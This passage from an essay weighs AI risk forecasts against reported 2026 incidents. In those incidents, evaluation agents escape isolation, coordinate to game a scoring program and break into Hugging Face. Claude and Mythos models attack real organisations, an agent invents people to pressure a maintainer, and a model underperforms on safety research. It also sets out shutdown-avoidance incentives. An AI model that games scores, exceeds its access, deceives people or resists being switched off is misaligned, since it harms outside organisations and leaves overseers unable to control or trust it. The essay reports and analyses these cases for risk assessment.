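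This repair works because distance along the course is close to what the designers care about. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a hospital is run. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws on moral philosophy and psychology to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Clark and Amodei suggested letting programs imitate people or learn from human feedback instead, but warned that these methods could have faults of their own.

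### From a faulty score to a dangerous machine

A boat in a game harms nobody. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued that the same kind of mistake could be disastrous in a much more capable machine:

1. People cannot state everything they want, so they give the machine a goal that covers only part of it.
2. A more capable machine finds more ways to reach the goal, including ways that its makers never considered and would have forbidden.
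3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and information, and much harder to reach after somebody has switched the machine off or changed its goal.
4. The machine therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid interference, even if its goal is harmless and nobody gave it a desire for power.

Omohundro and Bostrom each gave an example of a machine without malice. Omohundro's was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to play chess well. Bostrom's was a machine that makes paper clips and eventually uses everything within reach, including people, to make more of them.

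A machine has the same reason to avoid being switched off whatever its task. Suppose that a machine gets 1 point for finishing a job, that it will succeed 90 per cent of the time if it keeps running, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 points. Disabling the switch raises this to 0.9. Its makers could remove this incentive by deducting more than 0.09 points for disabling the switch. But a machine that persuaded its operators not to use the switch would gain the same advantage without the deduction.

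In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes how the problem could become permanent. The default result of rapid self-improvement, he says, is that researchers with shallow insight build a machine that improves itself haphazardly and alters its goals by accident. Once it is intelligent enough to improve itself without such accidents, its goals never change again, whatever they have become. He thinks the argument works just as well if this takes two years instead of a week.

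Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divide Omohundro's argument into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, that a machine could develop these drives, they consider nearly certain. The strong claim, that a machine very probably would, needs further assumptions:

- Many intelligent people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. If machines can have any motivation that people can have, intelligence alone does not produce the drives.
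- Omohundro expects machines to turn themselves into consistent maximisers of a goal, since a mathematical theorem shows that anything else is open to exploitation. But people are open to exploitation in theory and seldom lose much by it. A machine might also decide that rewriting its own goals was too risky.
- A machine that gains resources is a threat only if it is willing to harm people to get them. This is more likely if its goal is simple and leaves out most of what people care about.

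These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is the default, but they don't show that disaster is unlikely. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that designers keep the danger in mind.

### The objection from logical possibility

In the 2010s, sceptics replied that the argument rested on little more than logical possibility. Countless disasters are logically possible, and nobody can prepare for all of them. To decide how to respond to one, we need some idea of how likely it is and how it would happen. Researchers could learn very little about either from the AI of the time, which could play Atari games and recognise objects in photographs.

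One reply comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who report that critics often proposed easy ways to remove the danger and that defenders of the argument found a flaw each time. They suggest that any new solution that looks obvious is therefore probably wrong too. This is fair evidence that the problem is hard, but not that a disaster is likely.

MIRI's essay argues that if a company announces that it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, doesn't know how to control it, and thinks it could cause human extinction, then the company should have to show that it won't. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to build, but it isn't a reason to think disaster is more likely.

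The sceptics wanted evidence about real machines, and by 2025 there was some, although the blackmail attempts Amodei mentions took place in situations that testers had invented. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model that worked on one task over many steps. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describe what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

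1. On 8 July an agent with an apparently impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task.
3. Many agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. They began to look for ways to fool it.
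4. Some 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring program worked. They gained control of parts of its systems and took a limited amount of private data.
5. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

(These models write out their reasoning before they act. Where this account has an agent conclude or believe something, it refers to that text.)

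The attack has the same basic cause as the boat's circling, since the agents were trying to get a score by means that defeated its purpose. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Attempts at this sort of cheating became more common during the run, and the training then reinforced them. Such failures are therefore more than a logical possibility, and the way they arise is partly understood.

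Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. If agents could have reported "I cannot do this" and stopped, they would have had much less reason to look elsewhere.

The agents' behaviour fits the older argument in one important respect. Nobody told them to attack a company, but they started with a narrow task and sought passwords, computing power and information because these would help with almost anything. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect whatever might help the group.

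In other respects the agents were quite unlike the machines that Omohundro and Bostrom imagined. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something, which is the opposite of self-protection. They also adopted each other's goals. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

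More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did so although they realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The older writers emphasised how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value, but these agents could state the relevant rule and broke it anyway. Making a machine act on values it can already describe may be the harder task.

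It is less clear how far the agents meant to deceive people. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records, but in the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, though Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in.

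People also missed the warnings, as Altman had expected in 2015. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the staff who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. Nothing stopped the agents until 19 July, and by then they had also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterwards.

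The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such behaviour, including whether particular training runs were responsible and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

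### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation, and that three organisations were affected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

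Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
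- An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the unreleased model, which acted on false information from its makers and stopped when it discovered the truth. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew the target was real. All three models had been through Anthropic's safety training, so the training had not reliably produced the kind of machine Hibbard wanted.

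Anthropic adds that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This addresses the fear that a machine will develop secret ambitions, but not the problem of Omohundro's chess machine, which does harm while pursuing the goal people gave it.

The British cases are harder to blame on a misunderstanding. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times across seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

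In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who approved changes, but the volunteer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits the older argument, in which a machine grants a wish in a way the person would never have accepted.

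Impossible tasks were again only part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent could solve the task only by exceeding the intended limits. In others, the agent exceeded the limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task within them.

Anthropic found break-ins in about one test run in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs, or 21 per cent of its 43. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. The tests also differed. Most of Anthropic's runs may never have offered the model a route to a real company, and AISI counted attempts as well as break-ins. We cannot infer from either figure how often an agent would misbehave in an office.

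### Evidence that the danger is manageable

| Agents | Internet access | Did they recognise that the target was real? | Usual safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, mainly an internal model | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Often, and most continued | Reduced |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Yes, and continued | Off |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Suspected it, then decided otherwise | Off |
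| Anthropic, unreleased model | Open by mistake | Yes, and stopped | Off |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | Unclear | Filters off |

None of these agents had all the safeguards that the companies put around the models they sell. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls, the agents' tendency to attack its computers could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. By then OpenAI knew what to look for, which makes any monitor look better. Still, even half the reported reduction in attacks would be large.

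The safeguards leave a gap because companies often switch them off when testing their most powerful models before release, to see what the models can do. Even when switched on, safeguards do not always prevent the behaviour. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), a Polish report, the company Trajectory Labs ran a test in October with the model's built-in safeguards on. It asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which publishes the real problems, and some posed as its employees. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this. The instruction never to give up makes this weaker evidence of misalignment than the other cases, but a careless customer could easily write the same instruction.

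Newer models may be better behaved. The most recent of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, though one run of one model is weak evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer ones did better. The two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models noticing that they were in a test. If the models did better only because they noticed the test, they might behave worse in ordinary use than the results suggest.

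Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in September 2026. Outsiders have so far had limited means of checking such judgements. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

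A low present risk is compatible with the older argument, which was about far more capable machines. The agents of 2026 quarrelled, misread the rules of their test and left traces that people eventually found. They did not try to take over the world, and these cases do not establish that a superintelligence would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, thinks similar losses of control could easily occur in financial markets.

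Training can also have side effects. The same article describes an OpenAI agent that wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour came from training the model to resist hidden instructions in the material it reads, which was meant to prevent a different kind of harm.

OpenAI hopes that more intelligent machines will help to align superintelligence. MIRI objects in its essay that nobody knows how to build a machine that will reliably try to solve the problem. A recent result makes that objection more concrete. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra, its flagship model, met about 16 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when a coding task looked like ordinary research to improve AI, but only about 10 per cent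 when a matching task looked like safety research.

An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He thought it more likely that the model treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by 50 per cent. This looks more like excessive caution than sabotage, but in most of the sessions in which researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. If Astra helps to make later models safe, its users will have to check the quality of its work without relying on what it reports.

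## How much weight should danger get in a forecast?

A critic who says a forecast gives danger too little probability needs some idea of the right probability. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, so the usual substitute is to ask many informed people for an estimate. We can compare forecasts with their estimates, provided we also check who answered and exactly what they were asked.

### What AI researchers say

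AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered this form of the question. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

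AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,052 (10 per cent) replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median answer had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

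The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high answers. The political writer Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Five people who answered 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 per cent would produce almost exactly this pattern. The median is the typical researcher's answer. But a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should put the risk at the mean, about 18 per cent, because the person who said 55 might be right.

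Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about three-quarters of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or more, and nobody would open a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on it. But the answers are imprecise. The same survey's forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Rewording the question moved the date by 56 years, so it could presumably change the risk estimates too.

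The question also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a disaster. Moravec was fairly relaxed about machines replacing biological humans and carrying on their culture, an outcome most respondents would presumably call extinction.

More of the researchers were worried about misuse than about misalignment. Portfolio reports that around 70 per cent thought dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The most common worry was false information, at 83 per cent.

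These answers are nearly two years old, and opinion may have moved. In December 2024, the researchers were evenly split, with 34 per cent each preferring faster and slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, though that survey may have covered a different group of researchers.

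### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared two groups of forecasters in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.13 per cent that AI would cause one by 2100, while the AI experts gave 12 per cent.

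The superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at 4 per cent, nearly twice their figure for AI. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. For extinction caused by AI, they ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

It is unclear which group's forecasts deserve more weight. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. The experts know more about the subject, but about half of them dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried. In a later study, the institute had worried and sceptical forecasters examine each other's arguments, and neither side changed its view much. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come, since their forecasts for the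 next thousand years were closer. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

The institute repeated the question about catastrophe in May and June 2026, this time for two speeds of progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

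| Who answered, and when | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no end date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

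The last two rows matter most for judging the optimists. A low figure for danger is reasonable for someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely, but not for Kurzweil, who expects human-level machines in 2029, close to the rapid scenario. Anyone who accepts his dates should also accept the risk that the panel attaches to that scenario, in which AI accounts for an estimated two-thirds or so of the century's catastrophic risk.

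By this standard, Kurzweil's estimate of the risk was not too low. The "better than even" chance of survival that Joy quoted in 2000 allows for a larger risk than any median in the table. But the estimate had very little effect on Kurzweil's forecast.

Language models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing that includes reports of the surveys.

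### Several dangers and many years

Suppose, for illustration, that by 2045 there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse, a 5 per cent chance of a great-power war, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control over the machines.

1. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81.
2. If no two of them can happen together, their chances simply add up to 20 per cent, and the chance of avoiding them all is 0.80.
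3. If misuse and war happen only in futures where people also lose control, the other two add nothing to the 10 per cent, and the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90.

No matter how the dangers are related, the answer is between 0.80 and 0.90. It is probably above 0.81 because the dangers share causes. For example, a government that fears losing a race may skip tests, which makes both war and loss of control more likely.

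An optimist could accept any of these figures and still say that things will probably go well. But the world that Kurzweil and Amodei describe requires more than avoiding disaster, because the cures also have to work and reach people. If there is a 70 per cent chance of that once disaster is avoided, the overall chance falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

Small yearly risks also add up. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 16 years from 2029 to 2045 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 16 times, or about 0.85. The total risk is therefore about 15 per cent. It changes a great deal if the yearly risk rises or falls:

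| Yearly risk, starting in 2029 | Total risk by 2045 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% throughout | 1.6% |
| 1% throughout | 15% |
| 1% at first, halving every four years | 7% |
| 1% at first, doubling every four years | 46% |

If defences only grow along with the dangers, as Kurzweil claimed they would, the yearly risk stays level at best, as in the second row.

The same arithmetic shows why a probability of disaster means little without a time period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, or about 1 per cent a year. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade". The decade had only a little over three years left, so the change tripled the implied yearly risk.

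Other public estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He gave the same figure in an interview without specifying a period.

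### The most likely path and the expected value

A forecaster can describe the most likely future correctly and still mislead people who have to make decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good outcome is 100 points better than today and a disaster is 1,000 points worse.

| Chance of disaster | Most likely outcome | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Good | 98 − 20 = +78 |
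| 5% | Good | 95 − 50 = +45 |
| 10% | Good | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| 20% | Good | 80 − 200 = −120 |

Someone who reports only the most likely outcome would write the same optimistic forecast for every row. The expected value changes sign at a risk of about 9 per cent, which is between the 2022 estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts. With these stakes, the two groups would disagree about whether to go ahead, although both expected things to turn out well.

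An optimist can fairly question the figure of 1,000. If machines could end most disease, the good outcome might deserve 1,000 points as well, and going ahead would then be worthwhile at any risk below 50 per cent. The sum should also count people who would die while waiting for a cure. It compares going ahead only with staying as we are, though going ahead more carefully may also be an option. We can conclude very little about AI from the sum alone, but it does show that "things will probably go well" is an incomplete answer to somebody who is worried that they won't.

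### Why forecasts may be too hopeful

Kurzweil's trend lines track the cost of computing, not its use, so they don't show growing misuse. Predicting how people will use computing is possible but harder. The FBI's total for internet crime losses was nearly $21 billion in 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how far that total would rise, the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

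Optimists also tend to describe a single scenario. Kurzweil's scenario for 2045 requires machines to reach AGI roughly on time, stay safe until then, merge with people and reach nearly everybody, with no major war along the way. If each of these five conditions has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole scenario has a 33 per cent chance. Readers can find every step plausible and still overestimate the whole, because adding details makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely.

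Ordinary plans go wrong in a similar way. A couple who allow six weeks for a new kitchen have planned for the cabinets and the plumber, but not for a burst pipe or the builder's broken wrist. They leave these out because each is unlikely, but something of the kind is fairly likely to happen. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describes a related habit called optimism bias, where people think a bad outcome is less likely to happen to them than to others. He thinks AI researchers have it as much as anyone.

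A more obvious problem is that some forecasters have a financial interest in AI. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares AI companies with the tobacco firms that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He argues that people whose salary, reputation and shares depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that it may be dangerous. Altman and Amodei both run companies that need investors, and Andreessen is an investor. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that they are false. The tobacco comparison also fits Amodei badly, because he has published long essays on how AI might kill millions of people, and cigarette makers did not do that for their product.

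Bess offers the most philosophical explanation. He thinks Kurzweil treats history as a process with a goal, much as the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin did. On this view, the universe develops as an acorn grows into an oak, and the ending gives meaning to the suffering along the way. Bess accepts that the idea is attractive but objects that nobody could confirm or refute it without standing outside history and seeing all of it. He is also criticizing this idea when he complains that Kurzweil lacks "a sense of the tragic." He thinks that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, people should see that they probably have no fixed destiny, only many hard choices that they could get badly wrong.

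Kurzweil could reply that his graphs are measurements whose accuracy doesn't depend on Hegel. That reply supports his figures for prices and perhaps his dates, but not his confidence about the outcome. Still, a sense of the tragic can establish only that catastrophe is possible, not whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50.

### Why warnings may be too alarming

People who warn of disaster have interests too. A frightening estimate attracts reporters, donations and jobs. Hanania's article on how far to trust the experts carried an advertisement in which the company Mechanize called AI alignment perhaps the most important issue of our time and offered engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year. AI companies may also benefit when people think their products are powerful enough to end the world.

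Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His resignation is some evidence that he meant it, but he could still be wrong. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, by contrast, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

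That interview belongs to a series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Selection of this kind can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when organisers at Harvard asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question before an event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. Most of them had presumably come because the subject already worried them.

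Critics have made a similar complaint about the AI Impacts surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links them to effective altruism, a movement increasingly concerned with AI as a threat to human existence, and objects to how the question is framed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people have misunderstood the method and so underestimate how robust it is. In 2023, AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were about equal. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to reply. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

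A long list of risks can inflate the estimate of total danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of these a more than 10 per cent chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18).

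The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI causing a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a much lower threshold for deaths. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying these gives only about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. The two sets of answers are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely. Some clearly do overlap, since the same attack could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and adding up the risks would count it twice.

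A frightening story also becomes less likely with each added detail. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, who objects that every doomsday scenario is a long chain of ifs and that one broken link prevents the disaster. The same arithmetic counted against Kurzweil's story, and Shermer is right about any single scenario. A chain of five steps with even odds at each has only a 3 per cent chance of ending in disaster. But Yampolskiy points out that there are many paths to disaster. If ten such chains were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 per cent.

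The lack of a base rate is a harder problem. A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened, such as the share of houses that burn down each year. When an event has never happened, statisticians sometimes use a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which puts the chance of it happening in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of years without it. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives a risk of about 1.2 per cent a year. For superintelligence *n* is zero, so the rule gives one half, which reflects only our lack of data.

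Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says a virus is hard to build, partly because it needs the right parts in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake usually ruins it. If that were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

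Xing's objection is more useful than Khlaaf's because it concerns a particular step, and a future laboratory could show that he is wrong. But neither objection justifies an estimate near zero. A reader who distrusts surveys of AI researchers and everyone with a stake in the subject can use the superforecasters' 2022 estimate, which gave a 2.13 per cent chance, or about one in 47, of at least 800 million deaths. That estimate predates most of the recent progress. People who give low estimates may also be assuming that somebody will act on the high ones. On the institute's 2026 panel, some forecasters thought a catastrophe unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first.

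### Assuming failure and working backward

Planners can look for dangers they might otherwise miss by imagining that the plan has already failed and trying to explain how. Teams often defend their plan when they discuss whether it could fail, but having to explain a failure makes them look for causes.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, tried this in July 2026 in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He begins with the cures and longer lives that Amodei predicted, which he thinks quite possible. He then asks the reader to suppose that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly, for the United States or for everyone, and groups the possible explanations into five families:

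- **Misuse.** He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but is less sure about biological weapons.
- **Misalignment.** He thinks current models fail in ways connected to the task they were given, and do not secretly pursue some unrelated goal.
- **Concentration of power.** A government could use AI systems that never resign or leak to the press when it orders them to go after its opponents.
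- **A shift toward authoritarian countries.** China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and the gap is growing.
- **A "hot mess".** Several problems, none of them catastrophic alone, combine into something that is.

Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be through the hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries had intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from general use. With the best systems now hidden in laboratories and government agencies, China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one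 side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

The range of 0.80 to 0.90 covers only the three dangers on the list, but Barak's disaster begins with unemployment and public anger, which aren't on it. Although it ends in a war, someone who estimated the chance of war from relations between the United States and China might never have considered job losses. There are also several points in his example where governments could interrupt the sequence, for instance by supporting people who lose their jobs.

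Nobody can use the exercise to estimate how likely the failure is, because it begins by assuming the failure happens. It may even make the failure seem more likely than it is, as detailed stories tend to. Barak's example has about eight steps, and if each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 6 per cent chance. He offers it only as a rough outline and calls himself an optimist who thinks things will more likely than not go well.

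To reassure readers about misalignment, he argues that one AI system can monitor another because systems with different instructions will not conspire. The attack on Hugging Face in the same month partly fits his account, since the agents were after better scores, but some of them abandoned their own tasks to help the group. The case makes his assumption look less safe but doesn't refute it, because a monitor would have had different instructions from the start.

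Like Amodei, Barak worries that precautions against one disaster can make another more likely. He is particularly concerned about restricting the strongest models to governments and a few trusted companies. The illustrative sum left out the risk of tyranny. A policy that cut the risk of misuse from 5 per cent to 2 per cent could leave people worse off if it added 4 points to that risk. Barak therefore wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks. He would also give legislators, courts and journalists strong AI systems of their own, so they can monitor the people who control the other systems.

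## How have the forecasts and the warnings turned out?

Estimates of danger depend heavily on judgement, so each side's past predictions are worth checking. We can score a prediction fairly if it has a date and clear criteria for success, and if someone other than the forecaster judges it. Few predictions on either side meet all three conditions. Kurzweil's come closest, because in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

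### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who examined Omohundro's argument, twice recruited volunteers to mark these predictions. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers received the statements in different random orders and marked as many as they wished on a five-point scale from true to false, which gave 531 marks. Under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, a prediction could come true as late as 2011, but an ambiguous one did not get the benefit of the doubt. The test was whether somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and obvious predictions counted as much as bold ones.

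In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 34 volunteers marked 105 statements. Armstrong told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19 because the predictions were for the year before the pandemic.

Kurzweil (2010) also graded his own forecasts in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he rated 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", a combined 86 per cent.

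| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% ("partially correct") | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
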